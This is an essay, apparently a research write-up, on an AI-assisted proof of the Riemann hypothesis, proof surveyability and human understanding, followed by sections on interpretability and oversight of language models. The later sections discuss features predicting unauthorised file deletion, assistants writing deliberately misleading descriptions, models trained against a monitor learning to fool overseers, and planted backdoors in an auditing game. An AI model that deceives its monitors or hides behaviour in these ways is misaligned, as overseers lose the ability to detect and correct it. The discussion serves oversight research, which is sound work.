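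The Zagreb team noticed that some key steps in the code use, without attribution, results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. A human author would normally have named them and said which steps matter most and which approaches had failed. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Lean can check a proof without it, so readers have to reconstruct it themselves.

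It is less clear how new the ideas are. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different. Later accounts suggest it falls somewhere in between. Theta lifts, elliptic curves and the Croatian results all came from people. So did the idea of adapting methods connected with the Weil conjectures, which include a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved decades ago. But nobody seems to have built a tower of theta lifts like this one before.

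If so, the tower was a machine-only concept when the proof was finished on 16 November, and within three weeks a few specialists were learning it. The concept may also be reusable. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The extension assumes three outside results as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems. Because Axiom Math is an AI company, its extension is better evidence that the method can be reused than that people understand it.

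Tao has been much less impressed. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him saying "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and comparing their work to strip-mining. His complaint is fair about 17 million lines with no explanation, but less fair about the proof itself, which other people have begun to explain. The written accounts still need caution, because AI did much of the work on both of the long ones in the table and no independent mathematician has yet reviewed either in full.

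### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had their first big argument about an unreadable proof 50 years earlier, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

Appel and Haken's strategy is easy to follow. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. If it had a country with only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map that needs at most four colours. After colouring the smaller map, they could put the country back and give it a colour its three neighbours don't use. The original map would then need only four colours, so a smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours. Appel and Haken found a long list of arrangements of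 countries, at least one of which must appear in every map. They showed by similar but much more complicated reasoning that none can appear in a smallest five-colour map, so no such map exists. The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and only a computer could get through all the colourings.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a person can go through it and see that it works. No one had done this for the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians accepted the theorem partly on experimental evidence from a program run on a machine they had reason to trust.

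Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars. Simon proves many important theorems in the ordinary way. Later he starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down, saying only that he has checked them. Since he has always been right, the other Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko argued that the logic of relying on a computer is the same, but that we have better evidence for trusting computers.

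In 1980 the philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer just gives them a new way of checking. The Riemann case supports Teller on the question of knowledge. Claude is rather like Simon, but nobody has to take its word, because a separate and much simpler program checks every step. Mathematicians improved the proof of the four-colour theorem in the same way. A shorter proof appeared in the 1990s, though it still needed a computer, and Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* lists Georges Gonthier's 2004 formal verification of the theorem.

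But Tymoczko had noticed a real loss, because going through a proof used to give people both confidence and an explanation, and a computer check gives them only confidence. Tao says there is still no conceptually clear proof of the four-colour theorem. People understand the strategy and know that every arrangement on the list passes the test, but they don't know why they all should. Perhaps there is no further reason. If the theorem is true only because many separate cases happen to work out, a better mind wouldn't find a neat explanation either.

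### Are any problems closed to human minds?

None of this settles whether there are things that people could never understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues that there are no such things, and he calls people universal explainers. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation: any computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory, and a person with enough paper can carry out any computation by hand. An AI or an alien may be faster and remember more, but people can make up for this with tools. Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that has an explanation.

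For the Riemann proof, "enough time" could mean about 1,950 years, if a clerk read one byte of the exported proof every second, day and night. The clerk would then know only that each step obeyed the rules, which con-leche established in minutes. Someone can follow every step of a proof without grasping why the theorem is true, as Searle's Chinese Room illustrates.

Deutsch would accept this, since he thinks people understand something by creating an explanation for it, not by carrying out a computation. But then being able to carry out any computation doesn't prove that people can understand everything. His argument also requires that people can create any explanation that exists. The work of the past few weeks fits that claim, because people turned an unreadable proof into one that specialists are beginning to explain, but one success can't show that the claim holds in every case.

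The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky take the opposite view. They argue that because the mind is a product of evolution, like the eye or the stomach, the structure that makes it good at some things must make it bad at others. Chomsky's example is a rat that can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. The rat can't form the idea it needs, however long it practises. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding that theory. For humans, his main candidate is a theory of the connection between the brain and consciousness. On this view, it would be surprising if humans were the only species without such limits.

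In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett replied that the comparison with animals is misleading. A monkey that can't understand the answer to a question about electrons can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. People can ask about consciousness or prime numbers, and language lets them build new thoughts with no obvious limit. Dennett also stressed that people think in groups. For example, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a paper may have 20 authors who each understand their own part, while nobody understands the whole.

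Dennett's first point is weaker than it looks, because understanding a question doesn't guarantee that anyone could get through the answer. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some short statements have only extremely long proofs. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this, so no such formula exists. It follows that some theorems short enough to fit on a postcard have no proof that would fit in the observable universe.

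Even so, a proof that is too long for people to finish reading differs from what McGinn means by closure. His monkeys and Chomsky's rats lack a concept that no amount of time would supply, whereas people could follow every step of such a proof if they had enough time. The Riemann proof isn't known to be that long anyway, since it lost more than 99% of its lines in five days. Someone might have cited it on 20 November as a problem whose answer was closed to human minds, but its length didn't justify that conclusion.

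Formal proof is also an unlikely place to find closure. Every definition in Alpöge's code ultimately unfolds into Mathlib definitions that people wrote and three axioms that people chose, so a translation into human terms always exists, however long it is. A reader may still not see the point of a definition. Before this proof appeared, Buzzard imagined pressing a button and getting a billion lines that define one function after another and never explain why. That would be very hard to understand, but in the way that a badly written book is, and people can sometimes work out what such a book is about.

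On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of about 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and used a completely different approach. Brian Conrad of Stanford, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not in a state to submit. If the draft holds up, a person could find a reason for the Riemann hypothesis without help from a machine, which may also count against closure in this case.

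### Understanding as the goal

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks. William Thurston, an earlier Fields medallist, made much the same point in 1994. He thought mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not by the number of theorems they produce.

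Many mathematicians judged the Riemann proof by this standard. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects some of their reactions. Radziwiłł said mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Conrad thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The Fields medallist James Maynard was more hopeful and said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

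The papers that assumed the Riemann hypothesis applied it and depend only on its being true, so a mathematician writing in Nautilus (2026) goes too far in arguing that people can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works. The medallists' point is better, because a proof can also supply methods for other problems, and people have to understand those methods to use them themselves. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London makes the same distinction in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He made a good forecast that mathematicians would get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000.

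Slijepčević agrees that the present proof isn't the one mathematicians want. He says several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis exist, each with one or two pieces missing, and he hopes to fill one of those gaps with an idea from Claude and Alpöge's proof. He believes there is a short proof that shows the real reason the hypothesis is true, but he can't yet know this.

AI may help with that too. Before the announcement, Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, said he expects AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. He said language models already teach him things he doesn't know, and do so patiently. Much of the recent work fits his expectation. The Zagreb team used dozens of AI agents, Rubinstein used three companies' models, and Holtz wrote her note for humans with help from ChatGPT.

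Lean can reject a false step in a proof, but no comparable tool can check whether an explanation of the proof picks out the ideas that matter, or whether a reader has understood it. Tao warned in Live Science that AI answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Someone still has to read the 1,155-page written account to judge it.

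## Concepts inside language models, and what overseers can check

Every definition in the Riemann proof can be expanded into definitions that people wrote. This may not be possible for the concepts inside a language model, because training produced them and nobody recorded what they mean. The people who oversee AI systems want to find out whether a model has learned something dangerous before it does harm. This is difficult if the model's behaviour depends on concepts they don't have.

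### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, guessed that neural networks get easier to interpret as they approach human ability and harder once they pass it (Hubinger, 2019, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*). Very simple models are also easy to interpret. A formula that predicts house prices, for example, has one number for each factor, such as the value of an extra bedroom. Somewhat larger models are confusing, and Olah suspected that they lack the capacity for the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. The concepts get clearer as models approach roughly human level, and beyond that Olah expected "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

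Even at the peak of the curve, Olah didn't expect short explanations. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read, though it might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. The difficulty there would be the code's length, whereas the fall at the end of the curve would come from a conceptual obstacle.

Hubinger thought the fall might be avoidable. The prediction of a fall assumes that the overseer is an unaided person, and an overseer with AI assistance might keep up with more capable models, or at least not fall far behind. This is plausible, but the overseer would then need a way to check what the AI assistant reports.

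The curve rests on little evidence. Olah had noticed that InceptionV1, an image network, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. In the online discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113, said that language models don't follow the same pattern. He said tiny image networks are very hard to interpret, while tiny transformers are fairly easy and larger ones are harder. Olah replied that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition", and suggested other possible explanations for what he had seen. Weaker image networks may memorise more quirks of their training data or pack more unrelated features into the same neurons, or the pattern may be specific to vision.

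None of the observations Olah lists supports the fall at the end of the curve, which is the part that matters for premise 5. It is also unclear where a real model would sit on the curve, because a model can be far above human level at one task and below it at another. One participant pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already superhuman in some respects. AlphaZero is far above human level at chess, yet its network contains many familiar chess concepts, and grandmasters seem to have learned some of the unfamiliar ones.

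### Whether different models converge

If networks trained in very different ways end up with similar representations, the most likely reason is that they all learned from the same world. People learn from that world too, so convergence would make alien concepts less likely, though the networks could still all have converged on concepts that people lack.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that such convergence is happening. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to networks trained only on images, and gave the captions to networks trained only on text. For each item, they listed the 10 others that the image network represented most similarly and the 10 that the language model did. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists:

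$$s=\frac{\text{items on both lists}}{10}$$

Unrelated lists would score about 0.01 on average. Scores were higher for better language models, and the highest was about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

They offered three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. For one family of training methods, they also showed what the networks would converge on. These methods teach a network to tell things that occur together from things that don't, and the similarity it assigns to two things approaches

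$$\log\frac{P(a\text{ and }b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. If lemons and limes appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is $\log 8$. A network that saw every event in photographs and another that read about every event would arrive at the same number.

The proof requires that each event has exactly one picture and one description, and that neither loses any information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also note that developers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They don't expect convergence in systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure, where a shortcut may work better than a general representation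 of reality.

Several groups have since tested the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations a higher score when they contain more numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers offer 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the larger networks are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and counted only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Networks still agreed on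 which items were close neighbours, but not on how close they were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is unfair, because the neighbour test asks only which items are related, while the tests of the overall arrangement also involve distances. The researchers instead connected all the items in each network's space using the smallest total length of links. Networks agreed on which items to link more often than chance would explain, and more capable networks generally agreed more. As the researchers required the shared links to be closer in length, agreement weakened and rose less with capability. So the networks share some large-scale structure as well as neighbours, but their exact geometry differs.

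The number of items matters even more. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. Among millions, an image network's nearest match can be a car seen from the same angle, while a language model's is a caption about the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and that agreement with vision stopped rising for the most recent language models.

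Finding the same 10 neighbours among 15 million items is a very strict test, and even a score of 0.008 is far above chance. But pairs of image networks kept agreeing as the collection grew, so the test's strictness alone doesn't explain the fall. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. That would make it easier for an overseer to check whether a model distinguishes animals from vehicles than to find exactly where it draws a line.

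Similar representations don't guarantee similar reasoning either. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In each model, they found the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be right. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Outside mathematics, models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right.

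The high figure is less impressive given that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other on the same measure, while trained ones averaged 0.612 overall. Much of the similarity must come from the networks' common design. The drop is harder to explain by common design, since the models and problems were the same before and after.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that measures of similarity can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a frog snaps at flies but also at small dark pellets, so its visual system might represent flies or just small dark moving things. Similarly, two networks, or a network and a person, could agree on every example so far but disagree on the next because their concepts differ.

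### Comparing models with people

Psychologists compare people's concepts by asking which of three things is the odd one out, and researchers can ask a model the same question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects, from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model that also handles images. The judgements covered fewer than one in 200 of the roughly one billion possible sets of three objects, so the researchers looked for a list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices.

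A list of 66 numbers was enough for each group. The models' lists aligned strongly with the human ones, and their dimensions were easy to interpret, with meanings such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The human result also bears on premise 2, because people sort everyday objects as if they were using a 66-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. Presumably they attend to only a few of the dimensions in each comparison.

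Language models match human judgments even about some senses they lack. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when GPT-4 rates how similar colours or consonants are, its ratings reproduce patterns found in people's. GPT-4 must have learned these patterns from human writing or human feedback, so the match is evidence that models absorb human concepts, not that any intelligent system would arrive at them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a model's internal representations, rather than its answers, to predict people's similarity ratings and categories.

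*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on how people group things. As with pictures and captions, the models' broad categories were much like people's, but the models were poor at reflecting which members people find typical. Most people, for example, think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The models' groupings also compressed the information more efficiently, whereas people keep distinctions that a purely statistical summary would drop.

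These experiments could hardly have found an alien concept, though, because they use robins, hammers and colours, which people already have names for. A concept that only machines have might never affect how a model sorts such things. The experiments show that $C_M$ and $C_H$ share many concepts, but they provide almost no evidence about how much of $C_M$ lies outside $C_H$.

### One neuron, one job

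Researchers have to examine the network itself to look at the remainder, and for years its neurons seemed to be the wrong place to start. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of the neurons in a language model's middle layers. Changing the model's design raised this to 60%, but may have hidden other features more deeply. Results like these led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders instead.

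Opinion has recently shifted back towards describing language models in terms of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description using neurons needs about as few active parts as one using sparse autoencoder features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. A month later, Anthropic's researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

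If this holds for the largest models, interpretability gets easier, because researchers can study a network's own parts instead of a second network's reconstruction of them. But a neuron can have one job that nobody understands, making it "crisp but alien", so the concepts might still not be human. Even a complete list of jobs would leave out how the neurons work together. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and that the map isn't enough to understand the worm.

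### Finding what already has a name

Most features that researchers report are named after human concepts, but this is weak evidence that most features match such concepts, because the way researchers look for features affects which ones they find.

Some of the bias comes from the tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. If a concept doesn't fit these assumptions, the tool will split it into several features or miss it entirely. For instance, the curve that tracks the length of a line of text first appeared as ten separate features. Some versions of the method also discard weak activations, on the assumption that a feature is rarely both faint and important. If a network recognises men's retinas by adding up 80 faint cues, such a tool would discard many of those cues.

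Researchers can also introduce bias when they label features. To label one, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most and asks what they have in common. Any 20 sentences have something in common, and the researcher will notice what they have words for. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that this name encourages people to assume the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment, when it probably differs in ways nobody has studied. They suggest a name like "sentiment$_M$", with the $M$ for machine, as a reminder of the difference.

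Publication also favors features that people can interpret, since a feature with a clear meaning makes a better example than one nobody understood. Suppose people can name 300 of the 1,000 features in a network. A paper that illustrates 30 of those 300 could give the impression that the network is transparent, even if every statement in it is true.

Researchers can guard against this by testing their methods on untrained networks. Hewitt and colleagues mention an experiment in which neither people nor standard measures could distinguish a trained network's heatmaps from an untrained network's. Researchers can also directly measure what the named features leave out, by running the network on those features alone and recording which tasks it can no longer do. The studies of modular addition did something similar and showed how much of the network their explanation covered.

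### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues have tried out their proposal to coin new words for machine concepts. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns in training. To add a word, researchers create a new embedding and leave the rest of the model alone:

1. They collect pairs of answers to the same requests, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
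2. They add an instruction containing the new word to each request, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
3. They adjust only the new word's embedding, until the model becomes more likely to give the answers that show the concept.

The model behaves exactly as before unless a user types the new word. Users can combine the word with ordinary language, for example to ask for an answer with twice as much of the new quality.

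Two of the first experiments taught a human concept to Gemma, a small model from Google. Asked for an answer of 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, Gemma never managed it on the test questions. With a new word in place of "ensure", it succeeded much more often. The other word meant variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 and repeated this up to 100 times. Random guesses find the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time, since

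$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10}\approx 0.69$$

But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and a player who guesses only those two numbers can win at most two games in nine, however many guesses it gets. Gemma's chance of winning within 100 guesses was about 20%, and the new word raised it considerably.

Only one experiment went from machine to human. Gemma scored its own answers out of five, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated ones. Answers that were "extremely" what the word described averaged 3.8, and those that were "extremely not" averaged 3.2. In one of the latter, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. The word captured something about Gemma's ratings, but the researchers could describe its meaning only by looking at examples.

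Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried asking the model what its new words meant. They taught a newer Gemma seven words for simple qualities and put 12 questions about each word to it, and another model condensed the replies into a description. To test a description, they used it in place of the new word and measured

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{usual behaviour}}{\text{training examples}-\text{usual behaviour}}$$

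A score of 100% means the answers showed the quality as strongly as the examples used to teach it. The tests also included single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

| Quality taught | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
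| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, considering that Gemma had seen only examples. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This doesn't prove that Gemma has insight into its own concepts, because its replies may have shown the quality as well as described it, and the model that wrote the summary could have inferred the quality from them. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

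Some synonyms made no sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Nobody would have guessed from a dictionary that these models treat "lack" as a request for brevity, but anyone can now learn it, so the usage isn't alien.

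The researchers chose all seven qualities themselves, so the experiment tested communication about familiar ideas. Another of their words came closer to a real machine concept. It stood for answers that would be more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. People have no word or simple description for this quality. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when it saw five examples instead. So a new word can make a concept usable before anybody understands it.

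Later work has concentrated on this practical side. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats new words mainly as a way to control a model while training few parameters. It also describes evidence that models can have difficulty with new human words, too. Replacing a single word with a new coinage of nearly the same meaning almost halved the quality of machine translation.

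### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope behind interpretability as a principle with two versions. Strong explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Weak explanatory optimism holds only that they can understand most of it. An intelligence is of a suitable kind if its knowledge falls within some class of explanatory complexity, analogous to the complexity classes computer scientists use for problems.

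They say they offer no argument that either version is true. They ask others to define the class, decide how to measure "most", and then look for a proof or a refutation. Until someone does, the principle is hard to test, because a defender could always say that a baffling system lies outside the class. The idea follows Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers and is open to the same objection.

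Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard only the weak version as essential to interpretability, since researchers who could understand little of a model would have to find another approach. That seems right for scientists, but an overseer needs more, because the part that people can't understand may be the dangerous part. If people can explain 99.9% of a model's million decisions, a thousand remain unexplained, and a model that behaves well nearly all the time could cause harm in those.

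Even the strong version implies only that an explanation exists. A mathematician would need years to work through the written accounts of the Riemann proof, which is acceptable for a theorem, but a company deciding whether to release a model has weeks. In practice, an explanation that is too long or exceeds an overseer's capacity can prevent them from checking a model just as completely as alien concepts would.

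### Overseeing a concept without a name

If researchers find a feature that matters to a language model's behaviour but that nobody can interpret, they can still use it in several ways, much as doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked.

Overseers can use a feature to predict what the model will do even if nobody knows what the feature represents. If feature 4,071 has usually been active before the model deleted files without permission, an alarm on it is worth having. But when such deletions are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads to a deletion, and the alarm catches 99% of them while also going off for 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 deletions and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 is real. The feature may also stop predicting deletions in new situations, and an overseer who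 doesn't know what it means can't tell in advance which situations those are.

Overseers can also suppress the feature and see what changes. This tests whether the model uses the feature or merely carries the information, a distinction that mattered for race in X-rays. Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one language model's activations to predict whether another model's answers were right. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common result. When the researchers removed the relevant directions from the activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. The models may not use this information, or they may also hold it elsewhere. Even if an intervention stops the bad behaviour, the model might reach the same result by another route, or lose an ability that nobody thought to test.

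Hubinger suggested letting AI help, and another model could describe feature 4,071. The overseer can check the description by using it to predict when the feature will be active, or by the substitution test that Hewitt and colleagues used. But the substitution test can approve a description that misleads people. "Lack" worked on two different models, so a model checking it would have approved it, although a person reading it would have got the wrong idea. A description meant for people therefore has to be tested on people, by having them predict what the model will do in cases they haven't seen. An assistant might also write misleading descriptions on purpose, and an overseer who needs its help to understand the model would have difficulty noticing.

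Asking a model about its own concepts may not reveal all of them. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in July 2026, in a paper listed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. If feature 4,071 belongs to the automatic part, asking Claude won't reveal it. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable, since the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

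Once overseers have a tool that works, they may want to use it in training, by penalising the model whenever feature 4,071 is active. Hubinger quotes a warning from Olah and his co-authors that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it. The feature might stop activating while the behaviour continues in some other form. Keeping at least one tool out of training gives overseers a way to notice this.

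Studying the inside of one network can also explain only part of what an AI system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually deal with whole systems, in which a model may search the web, run programs or work with many other models. A marketplace can behave in ways that no study of a single trader would predict, and a large team of AI agents might do the same even if researchers had named every feature in each agent.

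Overseers can test how well their interpretability tools work. Hubinger describes an auditing game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must find the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the network's mistakes. After enough rounds, the players know how often their tools find planted faults, even if they can't name every concept in the network. But people choose which faults to plant, so that rate may overstate how often the tools would find a fault based on a concept people don't have.
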